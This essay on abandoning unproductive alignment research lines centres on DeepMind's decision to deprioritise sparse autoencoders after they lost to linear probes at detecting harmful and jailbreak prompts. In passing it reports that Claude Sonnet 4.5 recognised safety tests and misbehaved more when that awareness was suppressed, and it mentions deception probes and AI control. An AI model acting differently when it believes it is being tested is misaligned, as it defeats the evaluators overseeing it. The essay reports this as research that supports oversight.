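Early results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features consistently scored higher than those from other methods when a language model tried to explain them. Researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small models, and later trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. If an SAE's dictionary of features were complete and accurate, people could look up what a model was representing at any moment. Some hoped to go through all of a model's concepts and check that none was dangerous. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models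 and studying their basic science.

The update also mentioned that researchers had no true list of a language model's concepts to compare an SAE's dictionary with. Much of the work went into improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed the model's activations and how few dictionary items they used. But an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even when its dictionary items don't match the model's concepts.

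Korznikov and colleagues later demonstrated this with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 directions. Some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real text. Each of the four SAE designs they tested captured 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them very common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, the fourth design recovered nearly all of them, while one of the others recovered 3 out of 3,200.

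Real SAEs also had visible defects. In feature absorption, for example, an item for words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific item for "short" responds instead. By early 2025 the DeepMind team thought SAEs were far from finding a model's true concepts, and was not sure such concepts existed. But an imperfect dictionary could still be useful, and the team could test whether it was.

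### Detecting harmful requests

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* reports an experiment by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with very hard problems, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Many of the prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They counted a prompt as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

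The team expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses thousands of activations and can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. The team thought a probe that relied on a few SAE features would have to use the concepts that mattered, such as danger or violence, which should still apply when the wording changed.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and the test set of unfamiliar prompts had 3,850. The test prompts came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks that the probes had not been trained on, as well as new ways of making harmless requests look dangerous. In training, a prompt might quote a dangerous request but only ask how many words it contained. In the test, a prompt might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. A probe that detected only alarming words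 would misclassify these prompts.

The probes read the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| Probe | On familiar prompts | On unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One SAE item | Could not fit the training examples | Below the linear probe, though the best item came close in some cases |
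| About 20 SAE items | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy | Within 0.003 of the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The write-up is not quite consistent about how many items were needed. Its introduction says about 20 could fit the training examples, while a later passage says five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. Both passages say the SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

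The small drop in the last row reflects a large increase in errors, because the linear probe made almost none to begin with. It ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons on the original activations and about 1 in 20 on the SAE's copy. The copy had apparently lost information that helps to recognise harmful intent.

Before publishing, the DeepMind team tested its best excuse for the failure, which was that it had trained its SAEs on ordinary text and not on conversations. Tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, so the excuse explained only part of the failure. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the tuning data. Cold fusion's proponents, by contrast, could blame failures on poor loading because most laboratories had not measured it.

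The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One SAE feature responded to question marks and separated the harmful and harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless ones contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on question marks, so the results understate how useful the SAEs were.

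### The evidence from other experiments

The team described its probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also relied on three other studies, which had found that SAEs did poorly at probing, removing knowledge from a model and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations).

In the probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they imagined a researcher who tries several probing methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the final test results improved. This is a fair test of usefulness because the researcher never uses the final test's answers to choose a method.

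With plenty of balanced data, the imagined researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when there were few training examples, one answer was much rarer than the other, or many labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language, and ordinary linear probes often performed better than SAE probes.

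The agreement between the two probing studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of authors would be, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. Danchev and colleagues had found, in research on drugs and genes, that papers sharing an author almost always agree. But the DeepMind team had worked on SAEs for a long time and presumably wanted them to succeed, so any bias from its own interests should have favoured SAEs.

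Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget facts about biological weapons by holding the related sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at fixed values, but this worked less well than existing methods. Wu and colleagues reported in their paper's title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering. Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

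SAEs had some successes, but few against strong baselines. One study used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, which is a much simpler concept than harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology because they could combine evidence from a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a better probe without an SAE could do that too.

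*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), published two months before DeepMind's decision, also raised doubts about the early evidence that SAE items were easy to interpret. DeepMind's team did not cite it. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, a language model could explain the items from these random models about as well as those from trained ones. In another control, they kept the trained model but replaced its representation of each incoming word with fresh noise, and the explanations scored little better than guessing. This suggests that the items in random models got their meaning from patterns in the text.

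The control mostly discredits a popular way of judging SAEs, because a high score can come from items that anyone could find by counting words. It does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Items from random models mostly responded to one or a few words and were no more complex in later layers. In trained models, items responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if the model had learned more abstract concepts. The gap in scores was also larger for the smallest models.

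### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had chosen a poor task. In his view, even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts might not have beaten a linear probe. The experiment tested whether a classifier works better on unfamiliar examples when it relies on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. He added that if an ordinary classifier is good enough for a task, this counts against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular.

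A commenter on the post added that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A linear probe trained on their labels will learn their concept. An SAE might find the model's concept and score worse as a result, but still be the better guide to what the model is doing.

Marks proposed a task that he thought suited SAEs better. Suppose a classifier is meant to identify people's professions from short biographies, but gender and profession always go together in its training data. Without examples that separate the two, nobody can train a probe for gender alone, but a person can still read the labels of the SAE's features and remove those about gender. Marks and his colleagues had made this work. It later turned out that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method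 would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

Nanda replied that recognising harmful intent is something people want to do, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs cannot. He would have been content if SAEs had done only slightly worse. He also complained more broadly that if SAEs were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". But he and his colleagues partly conceded Marks's point, saying that in hindsight they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should have beaten probes. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs might have missed the right ones, and the experiment could not show which explanation was correct.

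The experiment was not a decisive test. Marks had not accepted it as one beforehand, and a good SAE might well have failed it. Suppose a useful SAE would lose to a linear probe half the time on a task like this, and a useless one would lose 95 percent of the time. By Bayes's rule, one loss roughly halves the odds that SAEs are useful, and four independent losses divide them by about 13. The real studies shared some authors and methods, so they were weaker evidence than four independent losses, but the example shows why the team could reasonably continue after one negative result and change direction after several.

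The team was also deciding only whether to spend its next year on SAEs or on something else, which is a much easier question than whether SAEs work. It thought the large investment in SAEs had made sense mainly because they might transform the whole field, which now looked unlikely. It did not tell others to stop, and it said it might return if someone made real progress on the main defects. Moderately strong negative results are enough to justify that kind of decision, and a mistake does limited harm as long as other groups continue.

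### Pragmatic interpretability

At the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team went further and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. It would instead look for problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure its progress with proxy tasks on current models.

SAEs were one of the main examples of what had gone wrong. Nanda's team now thought it had made significant mistakes in 2024 by trying to make SAE reconstructions more accurate without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". His team learned the useful lessons when it began comparing SAEs with simpler methods on actual tasks. SAEs proved quite good at suggesting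 explanations nobody had thought of, but probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

In one example of the first use, researchers studying why models make things up found SAE features that were active only for people or things the model had facts about. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know. A linear probe would have been little help at the start, because it needs labelled examples and nobody had known to collect them.

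The DeepMind team's main example of the second use was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised many of its safety tests and had shown no misbehaviour on some of them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations for two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although the DeepMind team said it would have predicted in 2024 that they would make such a task easier. The team acknowledged that the subtracted direction might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal.

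The new approach also applies to projects that haven't failed yet. The team first tries the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an open-ended project is promising. A researcher who has no proxy task to confirm the findings by then may extend the project once, but should otherwise move on. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this general style.

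Critics worried that this would discourage important science. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but said its members disagreed about how many. It thought interpretability already had plenty of such researchers.

The two-week rule would be a poor one for a whole field. Applied strictly, it would have ended genome-wide studies of depression, which found nothing for years before larger samples began to produce results. The rule makes more sense for a single approach to a problem, which is mostly how the team intends it, because a researcher who drops the approach can keep working on the problem.

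### SAE research since the decision

Other researchers kept working on SAEs after DeepMind moved away from them. In May 2026 *Tree SAE* still described SAEs as the standard way to understand a language model's internal activity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continued to build larger dictionaries. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used SAEs as a measuring tool to study repeated training on a model's own output. DeepMind itself announced Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of SAEs and related tools, three weeks after its essay on pragmatic interpretability.

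It is not surprising that research on SAEs has continued, since training one takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and anyone can download ready-made ones. A university group doesn't need DeepMind's approval or money to continue. Continuing may also be reasonable, because DeepMind never claimed to have shown that SAEs were useless.

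Some work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has moved away from safety. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites papers from this year on using SAEs to select training data and search documents. Other researchers dispute the earlier failures. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in a 2025 paper that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". This is a real improvement only if researchers can identify the right features before they see the results, because any failure could be blamed afterwards on choosing the wrong ones.

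Researchers are also examining the tests themselves, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Korznikov and colleagues approached the same question with a new kind of negative control. They randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model, which Heap and colleagues had randomised. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and never changed during training. In another, the directions could change a little, but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, on a scale where 1 means identical. If the standard tests measured whether an SAE had found a model's concepts, these versions should have done much worse than ordinary SAEs.

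| Test | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a language model can explain the items | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These differences are very small, but the version whose directions could change a little was less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Some of these SAEs may therefore have found real concepts imprecisely. Even so, small improvements on the standard tests are weak evidence that a new design is better, because severely restricting what an SAE could learn barely lowered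 its scores.

### Decisions at MIRI and Redwood Research

Other organisations have also stopped major lines of alignment research, but have published less of their evidence. In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began a research programme to find foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than ordinary neural networks. It kept most of the work private. In a December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported limited progress and said its research leaders were turning much of their attention to finding a more promising approach.

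MIRI's leaders made this decision themselves, based mainly on their own judgement that the work was going too slowly, and did not publish a failed experiment. Their separate mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason continued, and they published a good deal of it. Outsiders could hardly take over the private programme because they did not know what it contained. They also could not tell whether the idea was bad or a small group had been unable to make it work.

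Redwood Research left interpretability more gradually. In 2022 its researchers developed causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of how a network does something. They took all the network activity that the explanation treated as irrelevant and replaced it with activity from other inputs. If the explanation was complete, the network should have performed about as well as before, but its performance often dropped. By the end of 2023 Redwood was concentrating on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

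Redwood's leaders, like MIRI's, decided for themselves, but they had a test that others could repeat. Many researchers elsewhere carried on, and most of the work on SAEs came after Redwood had begun to move away. In 2025 Google DeepMind thanked Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood for making some of its arguments earlier. Their doubts had not stopped the DeepMind team from spending much of 2024 on SAEs. That choice may have been reasonable, since SAEs were new and might have succeeded where older methods had not. The episode also suggests that a team learns much more readily from its own failed experiment than from another group's doubts.

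These accounts all come mainly from the people who made the decisions, and they omit much that a historian would want. DeepMind's posts do not give the number of people or the computing time devoted to SAEs, so outsiders cannot compare the effort with what the team learned. The posts also mention internal disagreement without explaining the dissenters' case. People may also remember their decision to change direction as more orderly than it was, as Lakatos suspected of scientists who credit a crucial experiment years later.

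Published accounts of failure are also subject to selection bias, since a group that writes a long post about its failure is probably more willing than most to admit one. Other researchers may lose interest, change jobs or run out of money without announcing anything, and their projects then look unfinished rather than unsuccessful. A newcomer who finds such a project cannot know that someone has already tried the obvious next step.

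## Signs of unproductive persistence, applied to alignment research

Alignment researchers disagree about which of their lines of research are dead ends, and some think the field tends to keep the wrong ones. John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, argued this in *The Field of AI Alignment* at the end of 2024. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

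### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

Wentworth imagines two graduates who each get a few months of training or a small grant. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting a model's knowledge even when nobody can check its answers. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he continues, and his funders keep supporting him because they can see results easily but can hardly measure whether the work makes human survival more likely.

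If people leave hard problems faster than easy ones, a field can shift toward the easy ones even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter more. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 60 percent of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 20 percent on the easy one. After three years, about 6 people are still working on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one.

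Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, in which a third researcher, Carol, notices that a model could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to an easier version of the problem. She finds a reason only afterwards, for example that the easier version will help a little. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who he thinks are more likely to see how to begin, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

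If the argument is right, most researchers will work on lines with quick, visible results. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* fits this prediction, estimating that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering neural networks, compared with 1 to 10 on natural abstractions, Wentworth's own subject. But a line of theoretical work could also be small because it is a dead end, or because it is good but needs few people. By its own account, the review mostly captured problems on which people can already write papers, so it probably undercounts the work Wentworth wants more of.

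Wentworth also predicts that people leave hard problems soon after they come to understand them. Testing this would require following newcomers for several years and recording why any of them left. The review estimates that 20 to 40 people work on extracting latent knowledge, so researchers have not all left Alice's problem. However, much of that work consists of training detectors on present models, which Wentworth could call Carol's easier version. He also says that a researcher who flinches from a hard problem will always find another rationalisation. This part of his argument is very hard to refute, because any defence a researcher offers can count as a rationalisation.

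### What his critics answered

A critical review under Wentworth's post argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on. The value of adding one researcher to a problem is roughly:

importance of the problem × increase in the chance of solving it

Suppose the hard problem is 20 times as important, but one more researcher raises the chance of solving it by only 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the easy problem. That researcher's expected contribution is then 2.5 times as valuable on the easy problem. But the hundredth researcher on the easy problem will probably add less than the first. Once another researcher would add only 0.1 points there, the hard problem is twice as good a choice. So tractability justifies putting many researchers on easier problems, but not necessarily nearly all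 of them. Wentworth had acknowledged that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones.

The same review repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. One response to him was that many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost no one noticed the early paper showing that language models improve predictably with scale. If popularity was such a poor guide to good work there, the popularity of weak alignment work does not show that the field is failing.

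According to the review, Wentworth also got some facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. He had blamed recruitment through university clubs, which mostly attract undergraduates, but by the programme's own count, undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of its recent participants, and about half of those it accepts are working professionals. This weakens his account of where researchers come from, but Alice and Bob could just as well be professionals.

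People count alignment researchers differently depending on which research they think will work. *PSA* (2026), a short post by two people in AI safety, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The exceptions it listed included the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One person replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study honesty, interpretability and supervision in present models. They expected many lessons from that research to carry over to stronger systems, but agreed that the field underrates foundational work.

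### Seven signs and the data on them

The failed fields in earlier sections suggest seven signs of unproductive persistence. Some can be checked with simple counts, but hardly anyone has made those counts for alignment research. On overall progress, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs show the writer's intuitions rather than data.

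| Sign | Earlier example | What one could measure | What exists for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures always explained away | Candidate genes for depression | How often an excuse leads to a new prediction that comes true | No count |
| No gain over baselines | Machine translation in 1966 | Share of new methods that beat the simplest alternative | Comparisons for some methods, no overall count |
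| Effects do not grow with better instruments | Cold fusion by 2004 | The same effect on successive models, with better controls | A broad impression of improvement, no series by line |
| Own venues and reviewers | Cold fusion | Share of reviews and citations from outside the line | Lists of papers and posts, no such shares |
| Few funders | Remote viewing | Number of independent funders, and how much each pays | Names of funders for many lines, no totals |
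| No entry by outsiders | Fields dominated by a star scientist's collaborators | Share of authors each year with no earlier link to the line | Growth of about 20 percent a year overall, no figures by line |
| No stated condition for stopping | Cold fusion | Share of proposals that name one | No count |

Most of the available figures come from the *Shallow Review*, whose team spent only about two hours on each of roughly 70 lines of research and used language models to help sort more than 3,000 links. A commenter from the company AE Studio found that the entry on the company's work listed three papers with invented titles and a critique that did not exist. The entry now has the real titles. Such mistakes hardly affect a total of 800 links, but three invented titles would be half the papers listed for a line with six.

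The signs also differ in strength. Having few funders is a weak sign, because almost every new idea has few. A long list of funders may also reflect only one independent opinion, if the smaller funders follow the judgement of a large one. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder, could have this influence, since it appears in the review's entries for many different lines of research. Failure to beat a baseline is much stronger evidence, as long as the baseline does the job the new method is meant to do.

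### One empirical line and one theoretical line

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good empirical case for testing the table because other researchers have studied their failures closely. The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, provides a contrasting theoretical case. Its researchers want a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other.

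Part of the agenda is infra-Bayesianism, which deals with a world too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each outcome, while an infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 70 percent of the time. A bet that pays $10 on heads is worth between $4 and $7 on average, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed $5. A Bayesian who settled on 55 percent would value the bet at $5.50 and take it. Researchers try to prove how quickly an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible.

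| Sign | Sparse autoencoders | Learning-theoretic agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Failures explained away | Sometimes, though DeepMind tested its own main excuse | Hard to tell, since few experiments could fail |
| No gain over baselines | Present for detecting known concepts and steering, absent for finding unexpected ones | No agreed baseline |
| No growth with better instruments | Partly present: new designs improve scores that partly random SAEs nearly match | No measurement; one could check whether proofs need fewer unrealistic assumptions |
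| Own venues | Mostly absent: many separate groups publish | Partly present: papers, plus a large body of posts on the forum LessWrong |
| Few funders | Absent: "everyone, roughly" | Four named funders |
| No outsiders | Absent: 50 to 100 full-time researchers | Partly present: about 3, with a few newer authors |
| No stopping condition | No shared one | None in the review's entry |

The estimates of staff and funders are from the *Shallow Review*. SAEs show the strongest single sign, repeated losses to simpler methods, but few of the social signs. The learning-theoretic agenda shows more of the social signs but has had no comparable failure, mainly because there is no agreed test that it could fail. Someone who counted signs might therefore cut the learning-theoretic work and keep the SAE work, although the direct evidence against SAEs is much stronger.

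Counting publications would not help either, because a paper can be anything from a minor experiment to several years of mathematics. The review lists 44 outputs for SAEs, or roughly 0.4 to 0.9 per full-time researcher, and 6 for the learning-theoretic agenda, or roughly 2 per full-time researcher. This difference does not show that the theorists are more productive.

A young theory and a dead one look alike in most of the table. Each has a few researchers who mainly read one another, no practical result and a long list of unfinished steps. The list should change differently over time. When a young theory is doing well, researchers finish some steps and outsiders start using the results for their own purposes, whereas in a dead theory each proof leads mainly to more definitions. The survey's estimates can't show this difference because they describe one year, and seeing it takes at least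 two observations some years apart.

### Continental drift and neural networks

Scientists have also abandoned ideas that turned out to be right. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. But the forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents, and poor measurements of longitude led him to believe that Greenland was moving away from Europe by ten metres a year or more. The real speed is about two centimetres a year. American geologists were mostly hostile to the idea at a meeting in New York in 1926, and it remained unpopular in much of the world for forty years.

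A few people kept working on continental drift, usually from positions that did not depend on the theory. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist already respected for dating rocks, suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit could see the evidence in local rocks, and the Carnegie Institution, an American foundation, paid for him to compare them with rocks in South America.

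The idea that continents move came back because of new measurements. In the 1950s, researchers used the magnetism of old rocks to work out where the rocks had formed, and the results made more sense if continents had moved. Surveys also found magnetic stripes on the sea floor. New rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads 2 cm a year to each side of an underwater ridge, the rock formed since the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should make a stripe about 16 km wide on each side. Opponents could not easily explain matching stripes in another way.

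Neural networks fell out of favour twice. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, was a network with one layer of adjustable connections. In its simplest form, it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of perceptrons mathematically. The simple version above cannot learn to output yes only when exactly one input is 1. To output yes for each input alone, w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t, so their sum must be greater than 2t. To output no when both inputs are 0, t must be at least zero, which makes 2t at least as large as t. The sum is therefore greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1. Adding one more layer solves this problem. Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but they also suspected, wrongly, that extra layers would not help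 much in general.

Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, after researchers popularised an efficient way to train networks with several layers, and declined again in the late 1990s, when other methods often worked better and were easier to analyse. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others carried on. They had university or laboratory jobs and at least one practical success, since banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques. From 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, paid for a small programme that brought them together. In 2012 a network from Hinton's group made errors on about 15 percent of images in a large recognition contest, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The group had trained it on over a million labelled images, using graphics processors.

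In 2005, neural networks would have shown several of the warning signs in the table. They often lost to baselines, had few enthusiastic funders and were unfashionable with outsiders. Their supporters also made the excuse that networks needed more data and faster computers. Like the geneticists' excuse about small samples, this led to a prediction that people could later check. SAE researchers could make a similar prediction by stating which improvement in dictionaries should make SAEs beat probes at detecting harmful requests, and by how much.

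These two cases are famous because the neglected idea was eventually accepted. Minority ideas that a few people preserved for forty years and that came to nothing are probably much more common, though nobody has listed them. Mitogenetic rays are one example.

### How much insurance to buy

The case for supporting a minority also differs between the two fields. The sea-floor surveys that revived continental drift did not depend on people who already believed in it. Navies and oceanographers had their own reasons for mapping the ocean, so more money for drift in 1935 might have changed little. In neural networks, the researchers who had stayed made the breakthrough. Supporting a minority is most valuable when a revival would need skills that nobody can quickly rebuild.

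It can also require few people. Suppose that 300 people do alignment research, in line with the estimate of a few hundred in the reply to *PSA*. Reserving 5 percent of them would support five groups of three, each about the size of the group working on the learning-theoretic agenda. If each group independently had a 3 percent chance of producing something essential, the chance that at least one did would be 14 percent. The 3 percent figure is a guess, and the chance of at least one success would be much lower if the groups all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

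The case for cutting is strongest for large lines of research. Halving the number of people working on SAEs would free 25 to 50 researchers, while closing the learning-theoretic agenda would free about 3. A funder would only have to decide that the fiftieth SAE researcher adds less there than elsewhere, not that SAEs are a dead end. A small group can then preserve the skills in case someone fixes SAEs' main defects.

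There are two serious objections to keeping many small lines of research. First, if Wentworth is right that very few people can make progress on the hardest problems, three of them may be a large share of the total, so leaving them on a dead theory is a bigger loss than their salaries suggest. Second, a line that could only matter after several decades, as continental drift did, is a poor hedge for researchers who expect to need answers much sooner.

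### Rules for stopping

A written stopping condition is useful because researchers choose it before they know which result they will have to explain. Suppose critics pick ten tasks that suit SAEs, and the team agrees to stop if SAEs beat the best simple method on fewer than three. Suppose also that a useful SAE has a 50 percent chance of winning each task and a useless one has a 10 percent chance. If the tasks are independent, this rule would stop 93 percent of useless projects and about 5 percent of useful ones. It would do much worse if the tasks all shared a flaw, such as training examples that a simple method could exploit.

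Some laboratories already use such conditions. DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, limits open-ended projects to two weeks. When X, a research company owned by Alphabet, tried to make fuel from seawater, it decided early on what price would justify continuing. It ended the project when it saw no way to reach about $5 a gallon within five years, and published what it had learned. Many clinical trials also have rules for stopping early if a treatment is unlikely to prove useful. Progress on alignment is harder to specify than a price or a patient's survival, so theorists would need a different kind of condition, such as proving a named result under realistic assumptions by a certain date.

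When researchers agree on a test with their critics beforehand, the results are harder to explain away, but there is no guarantee that anyone will give up their theory. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for experiments in which supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. The main results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of both theories, and neither side abandoned its own. The experiments still gave everyone else better grounds for judging the theories, which may be the most a funder can expect. Sam Marks and the DeepMind team would have benefited from such an agreement before the SAE experiment, since they later disagreed about whether it was a fair test.

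Money reserved for unpopular research needs to be protected from the process that selects popular research, and neither cold fusion panel set up such a reserve. In alignment research, AE Studio pays for about 15 people to look for overlooked ideas and build prototypes, according to the *Shallow Review*. It favours methods that improve safety and capability together, so it is unlikely to revive an abstract theory. The review also lists Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, which offered $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million each. This spreads the money but does not reserve any for ideas that most reviewers dislike. A funder could create such a reserve by letting a few people each choose one project without anyone else's approval.

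Publishing negative results is the easiest of these rules to follow, and some alignment researchers do it. Max Harms, who had proposed that an AI's only goal should be to remain correctable by people, published *Serious Flaws in CAST* about his own proposal. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that his group's tests for early signs of scheming had done little to predict the results of its later tests. The *Shallow Review* lists both among its outputs. It also has a "graveyard" for inactive lines of research, which contains two entries, compared with about 70 active lines. The graveyard probably misses most of the lines that end, because if only 2 in 70 ended each year, a line would last 35 years on average, longer than most of this field has existed. Some lines may disappear when the survey's editors merge one category into another.
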